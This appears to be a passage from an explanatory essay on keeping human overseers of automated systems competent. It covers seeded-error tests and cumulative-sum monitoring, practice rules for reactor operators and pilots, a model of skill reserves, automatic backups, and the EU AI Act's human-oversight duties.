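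Overrides in real work can be poor decisions, so counting them shows little about operators' skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. The review *Man and machine* (2026) points out that the sample of 62 judges was small.

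It is more informative to check whether people override the system when it is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova could do this because a glitch had caused a risk-scoring tool to show workers at a child-maltreatment hotline some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

Few organisations have such a useful glitch, and auditing ordinary decisions is slow. The better of the two hypothetical reviewers leaves five errors among 495 accepted decisions, so an auditor who rechecked 100 of them would find only about one error. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows where they are.

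### Adding up small shortfalls

If an organisation plants 20 errors a month and a reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 65%, the average number caught drops from 16 to 13. A single month with 13 catches is weak evidence of a decline, because a reviewer who still catches 80% on average has about a 9% chance of catching 13 or fewer.

Cumulative-sum monitoring, often called CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive months. The organisation picks a reference level halfway between the good and bad averages, which is 14.5 here. Each month it adds the shortfall below that level to a running total, or subtracts the surplus, and never lets the total fall below zero:

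$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + 14.5 - x_t)$$

where *x* is the number of errors caught that month. An alarm goes off when the total reaches 6. For example:

| Month | Errors caught | Shortfall below 14.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 15 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

The floor at zero matters because years of good results would otherwise build up a credit that could hide a later decline.

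After the catch rate falls to 65%, the alarm takes an average of about four and a half months to go off. If the rate stays at 80%, a false alarm occurs about once in 40 years. A simpler rule, which sounds the alarm whenever a reviewer catches ten or fewer errors in a month, produces slightly more false alarms and takes about eight months to detect the decline.

Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the catch rate falls only to 72.5%, the total has no tendency to rise or fall, and the alarm takes roughly a year and a half. An organisation that monitors 50 reviewers separately should also expect about one false alarm a year. Even a correct alarm doesn't reveal the cause, because the catch rate can also fall if the organisation starts planting harder errors.

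Okumura and colleagues used cumulative sums in their three-year study of colonoscopy. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* overstates the method's merits by calling it independent of sample size. An organisation that plants five errors a month instead of 20 needs about four times as long to collect the same amount of evidence.

### The automation-debt warning

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose an "automation debt" warning based on a list of the tasks in a process, the average time each takes, and whether the organisation has automated it, so no test is needed. The warning goes off when automated tasks make up at least 80% of the total time, unless regulation requires a human role in one of the remaining tasks.

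Their example is a bank's loan process with five tasks of equal length. If the bank automates all five, the warning goes off. If the law requires a person to supervise underwriting, the task of assessing the loan's risk, the automated share is exactly 80%, but the legal requirement cancels the warning.

This exemption is hard to defend. The supervisor may have approved every loan for years without reading the file, and supervising underwriting provides no practice at tasks such as verifying identities. The warning would have gone off if the bank had kept the same person in the same role voluntarily. Citigroup's second monitoring team also existed because of a regulation, and it was little help in 2022.

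A more basic problem is that the warning measures how much of the work is automated, not how well staff can do it themselves. A bank whose staff process loans by hand every Friday gets the same score as one whose staff have never done it. The score also depends on whether the bank times the tasks before or after automating them. If each of the five tasks took 20 minutes by hand and the bank automates four, the automated share is 80% based on the old times. If the automated tasks now take one minute each, the share based on the new times is 17% (4 ÷ 24).

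Other parts of the proposal cover how much experience a job requires and whether a manual backup exists, which are facts about the job and not the people doing it. Staff at Santander bank's AI lab set the weights and thresholds by consensus. In July 2026, they were still checking the method against past automation decisions and had no results. For now, the warning is best used to choose which processes to test first.

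### What air traffic controllers report

Staff may notice problems that don't appear in logs. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers for a doctorate in aviation law. In a 2026 article published by allAfrica, Hendrikse lists complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills among the survey's key findings. The article is mainly about South Africa, but the respondents also came from the US, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates.

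It isn't clear how much of this the controllers said themselves. The abstract of Hendrikse's thesis, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (2025), presents complacency and loss of manual skill as findings from the review of earlier research. It lists other findings from the survey, including that controllers follow procedures even when these are inaccurate and that automation failures greatly increase their workload. But in the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), Hendrikse says controllers reported excessive trust and lost skills in the survey. None of these accounts gives the number of respondents. Even if many controllers reported such problems, a single survey can't show that the problems were growing.

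The article also cites safety records from South Africa. In 2021–22, accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft, rose by 69%, and incidents rose by 77%. In 2023–24, controllers filed many more incident and hazard reports. But the 2021–22 increases followed a pandemic year, when people flew less, and controllers may have filed more reports in 2023–24 because they had become more willing to do so.

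South African air traffic control had other problems too. The Citizen's *Air traffic control alarm* describes understaffing, fatigue and outdated or unmaintained equipment. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that controllers were leaving for jobs abroad and that Johannesburg's main control system had failed while its backup was unmaintained. Any of these problems could cause more incidents even if the remaining controllers were as skilled as before.

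Most controllers in the survey used workarounds because their automated systems did not work well together. This may be the survey's most useful finding for detecting gaps, because a manager can check a reported workaround by watching the work, while a general feeling of rustiness is much harder to check that way.

Self-ratings may also be useful if an organisation compares each person's answers with their own usual ones. In the coding experiment, 16 participants caught one hidden error and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the error. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not necessarily check more than others.

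### Does any indicator predict failures?

None of these studies shows that a change in one of the six records predicts a later failure. Dissanayake and colleagues measured accuracy in the same tasks as review time, and so did Dell'Acqua. Yu and colleagues had no record of defects. Ebbatson's study of pilots linked recent practice to simulator performance, but not to accidents.

Most organisations have too few serious failures to check on their own whether indicators such as review time reveal a growing gap. They could instead record the indicators for a year and then give the same people an unannounced test without the automation. If the people whose review times had fallen most also did worst on the test, review time would be a useful warning sign for that job.

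Some workplaces can skip the indirect signs because they routinely record results. Pedersen and colleagues, for instance, took the Norwegian doctors' detection rates from a registry. A clinic that sometimes works without AI can monitor unaided detection the same way if it accounts for changes in its patients.

### When records become targets

These records are easiest to trust when nobody has a reason to manipulate them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge staff performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target.

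A reviewer who must spend a minimum time on each review can leave the window open while doing something else. A reviewer who must meet a quota of overrides can pick decisions at random, which in the earlier example left more errors than having no reviewer. Punishing people for near misses is likely to reduce how often they report them rather than how often they happen. Productivity goals may also work against careful review by rewarding people for accepting an AI's output quickly, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes.

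Seeded errors are harder to game as long as staff can't recognise them, but they still produce a score for each person. Reporting only team averages would protect individuals, but it would also obscure one person's decline. If one member of a team of ten drops from catching 80% of errors to 65%, the team's average falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, alongside data on later defects. An employer could keep those figures from managers, but would then depend on the reviewers to act on them.

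## What keeps the gaps from growing, and at what cost?

Detecting a gap helps only if someone then repairs it. Some regulators act before a gap appears by setting a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent hands-on work that an operator must do to remain qualified.

### Two practice floors

US federal regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*) require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before resuming their duties. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

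The shift minimum mostly measures attendance. An operator meets it by carrying out the duties of a post that requires a licence. If the reactor runs steadily for all seven shifts, the operator might not handle any faults. The calendar quarters also allow long breaks. An operator who works the first seven days of January and the last seven days of June satisfies the rule in both quarters, despite spending more than five months away from the controls.

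The annual operating test and the retraining programme come closer to ensuring that operators have the skills they need in an emergency. By default, operators practise startups, manual control of the plant's feedwater, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year. They practise other events every two years, including failed nuclear instruments and the malfunction of an automatic system that controls the reaction. They can do much of this in a simulator. The exercises that most resemble losing the automation are therefore among the less frequent ones. Senior operators also get credit for directing an exercise without touching the controls, and a plant can replace the standard list with an approved programme based on its own analysis of the job.

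Plants have to keep each operator's test answers and evaluations until the operator's six-year licence comes up for renewal. A plant could use these records to see whether an operator is getting worse at the job. Nobody could check this for the Air France pilots or AccComp's accountants.

The airline rule requires much less. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and a simulator counts. The rule doesn't mention flying by hand. eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, a more general rule for pilots in command, requires them to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls" for the three takeoffs and landings.

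A pilot can meet the rule of three landings in 90 days by averaging one a month. That is less practice than Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots had, who had made two to four landings in the previous month and still did worse than their short-haul colleagues.

The recency rule requires more of pilots who have lapsed. To return, they must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure and one landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and can require further manoeuvres. The rule requires none of this from pilots who make three uneventful landings within the required period, though they do take separate proficiency checks. Neither set of landings would have given the Air France copilots the practice they lacked in flying by hand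 at high altitude.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

An organisation might let a skill fade and plan to retrain people if the automation fails. Gan and Gan show why this leaves the organisation unprotected until the retraining takes effect. In their example, the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and retraining doesn't start to help until four periods after the failure.

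| Periods since the failure | Skill if people start at 1 | Skill if people start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

People who start at exactly the required level fall short after one period. To last until the training takes effect, they need

$$\text{starting skill} = \frac{\text{required skill}}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training helps. Here *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 4, so the answer is 1/0.9³, or 1.372. The exponent is 3 because skill shrinks three times before the last period that people have to cover without help. If training took ten periods to help, they would have to start at 2.58.

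The reserve looks smaller when expressed as a test score. Suppose people must catch half of all errors without their checker, while wrongly rejecting 5% of correct work. In Gan and Gan's detection model, a team with the full reserve catches about 60% of errors when the checker fails and 50% three periods later, while a team that starts at 50% drops to about 41%. An organisation that tests its staff should therefore set the pass mark above the level it needs in an emergency.

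The reserve of skill can be smaller if trainees are already on their way to joining the team. For example, if trainees who will add 0.2 to the team's skill are due two periods after the failure, a starting level of 1.125 is enough. A training budget doesn't reduce the reserve if no one is being trained. The reserve can also be smaller if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if the failure is sure to end before the training would have helped.

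Gan and Gan also estimate the cost of a reserve by requiring an organisation to always have enough skill to catch at least half of errors if its checker fails. With the weak or medium checker from their earlier example, this requirement adds nothing to the cost, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it adds about 15%.

Even so, the strong checker still has the lowest total cost, including expected harm from missed errors. Its cost rises from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, compared with 1.203 for the medium checker. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that an organisation can sometimes have both better automation and a reserve of skill, by spending part of what the automation saves on the reserve. With a fixed requirement, the organisation also doesn't have to estimate how often rare failures occur, which may not be clear from its own history.

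### What the other remedies achieve

A reserve of skill has to come from practice, and a simulator is the obvious place for it. Gan and Gan cite a pooled analysis from medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. This is good evidence that people can learn from simulators, but it doesn't show how often they must return to the simulator to keep a skill.

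Drills can also miss the situation that matters, as the Air France pilots' practice with unreliable airspeed did. A more useful drill would probably vary the failure and come without warning, but it would take more of the instructors' time because they would have to keep inventing new failures.

The evidence for occasional manual work is somewhat better, because Ebbatson and Tatel both linked it to better performance. Neither result shows how much an extra hour of practice improves skill, because Ebbatson's is a correlation and Tatel's compares different studies. Practising on real work also has risks, as the tail strike at East Midlands showed.

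Exposing people to automation failures addresses trust and attention more than manual skill. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught more failures when the software's reliability varied. But Dissanayake and colleagues suspected from their coding experiment that a single failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Too many staged failures could also leave people with a lasting distrust of the system.

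Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide first, made them less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff may resist them.

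Judging first also gives operators practice, and each recorded judgement is a small test of their unaided skill. The main drawback is time. If judging a case alone takes ten minutes and checking the machine's answer takes two, doing both takes twelve. An organisation that does both for a random tenth of its cases, and only checks the machine's answer for the rest, averages three minutes per case and still gets a steady supply of unaided results. The method suits loan files and X-rays better than a control room, where the automation acts before anyone could record a judgement.

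Better displays can prevent a loss of awareness, sometimes cheaply. A loud alarm connected to the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver would have cost almost nothing compared with the $7 million grounding. But a display can't give operators a skill they lack, and they may ignore what it shows, as AccComp's accountants mostly ignored their software's explanations. Adding alerts can also cause problems, as the 711 warnings at Citigroup showed.

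For people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that help users catch up with what an agent has done, deliberate pauses at important steps, rotation between jobs, and work that preserves expertise. The proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't measure their effects. Rotation might restore people's attention within a day but give them less practice at each job.

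### The case for doing without a human backup

All of these remedies assume that people should be ready to take over, which may be wrong for some systems. If automation does a task much better than people, then people will do worse on every case they handle for practice, and they may still perform badly when the automation fails.

With Gan and Gan's strong checker, an organisation misses about 7 of every 1,000 errors. If staff check a tenth of the work without it to stay in practice, and catch 75% of the errors there, the organisation misses about 31. Suppose this practice means that staff still catch 75% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 21.5%. It then reduces the total number of missed errors only if more than about 4% of errors arise while the checker is down.

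Reaching a high standard without automation can also require an unrealistic amount of skill. In Gan and Gan's model, unaided staff would need 6.3 times the specialist skill that the organisation with the medium checker keeps to catch 99% of errors at the same rate of false alarms.

People can also make a good system worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

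Several kinds of protection need much less human skill:

- **A second automatic check.** If the organisation with the strong checker kept its old weak one on standby, it would catch 53% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%, with no extra training. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, protective functions that engineers had already built were enough to prevent every dangerous outcome.
- **A safe shutdown.** A trading firm can cut off a faulty router automatically once its total exposure passes a limit. Knight Capital had no such automatic limit.
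- **A delay.** If a physical block had prevented Enbridge's operators from restarting the pipeline at Marshall until someone had inspected it, they could have misread the pressure all night without making the spill much worse.
- **More caution.** While its checker is down, an organisation can reject anything doubtful. In Gan and Gan's model, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5% raises detection by the least practised staff from 21.5% to 50.6%. The rejected work then has to wait for someone to sort it out.

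US nuclear regulation has moved some way in this direction. Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It lets certain plants use operators under a general licence, which reduces the need for site-specific licences. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that this applies particularly to designs that don't rely on people for core safety functions. Such plants still have operators, but the reactor's safety depends less on what they can do.

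The rules for existing reactors may loosen too. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff in September 2026. The article's list of changes doesn't mention the minimum number of shifts.

### When each side is right

The objection to practising on real work is strong only if nothing catches the resulting mistakes. An organisation can have a person judge a case before running the checker on it, so that staff get practice and few additional errors get through. Simulators avoid the risk altogether. Both options take resources, but organisations rarely have to choose between unprotected manual work and no practice at all.

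A second check helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm failed this way, and at Citigroup missing market data disabled two checks at once. An organisation that replaces people with a backup system therefore has to test that system under the failures it expects, as it would have to test the people.

Keeping people in practice is the better choice when the process can't safely stop or wait, the likely failures would also disable the automatic backups, and tests show that practised people can do what is needed in time. Air France 447 meets the first two conditions, because an airliner can't stop in mid-air and the blocked tubes disabled the autopilot and the stall protection together. The 13 similar flights on which crews kept control suggest that it also meets the third.

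It is better to do without a human backup when the system can reach a safe state on its own, when a tested and independent second check performs at least as well as people would, or when events move too fast for anyone to intervene, as in high-speed trading. Many medical examinations meet the first condition, because a clinic whose AI fails can postpone a routine screening colonoscopy by a few days. A patient who is bleeding can't wait, so the same clinic may still need some doctors who are good at working without AI.

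Removing one duty often leaves another. If a chemical plant shuts itself down, people still have to find the fault and restart the plant, which is risky. With more automatic shutdowns, operators would need less practice at rescuing a running plant and more at restarting a stopped one. Someone also has to maintain the shutdown system and set its limits, which is where Citigroup's controls failed.

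The hardest case is a failure that nobody has foreseen. Engineers can't build a backup for a problem they haven't imagined, which is a reason to keep people in the system, but people also do worse with unfamiliar problems, as the airport screeners did with items they had never seen. Gan and Gan state that their calculation has not been shown to protect against unknown kinds of failure. A large reserve of skill may help with surprises, but nobody can work out in advance how large it should be.

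### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

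Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so the requirement to stay alert to it offers less protection than it seems to. Mitchell and colleagues also object that governance frameworks give little guidance on whether overseers can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

The larger omission, which Gan and Gan point out, is that the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent over time when AI does the routine work, or how anyone is to verify that they could cope if part of the system became unavailable. A hospital could appoint a competent radiologist and never test how well that person reads scans without AI. A regulator might interpret "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, but without a required test or minimum amount of practice, it would be hard to tell when the competence had lapsed. The EU's rules for algorithmic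 trading go further by requiring firms to train the relevant staff continuously and evaluate their skills regularly.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028, so the original dates may no longer apply.

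Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check automated work, which a deployer can do without waiting for a more specific law. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the automation, regularly take an unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision after falling below the minimum. The organisation would base that minimum on the errors its reviewers have to catch, which would avoid the main weakness of counting shifts or landings.
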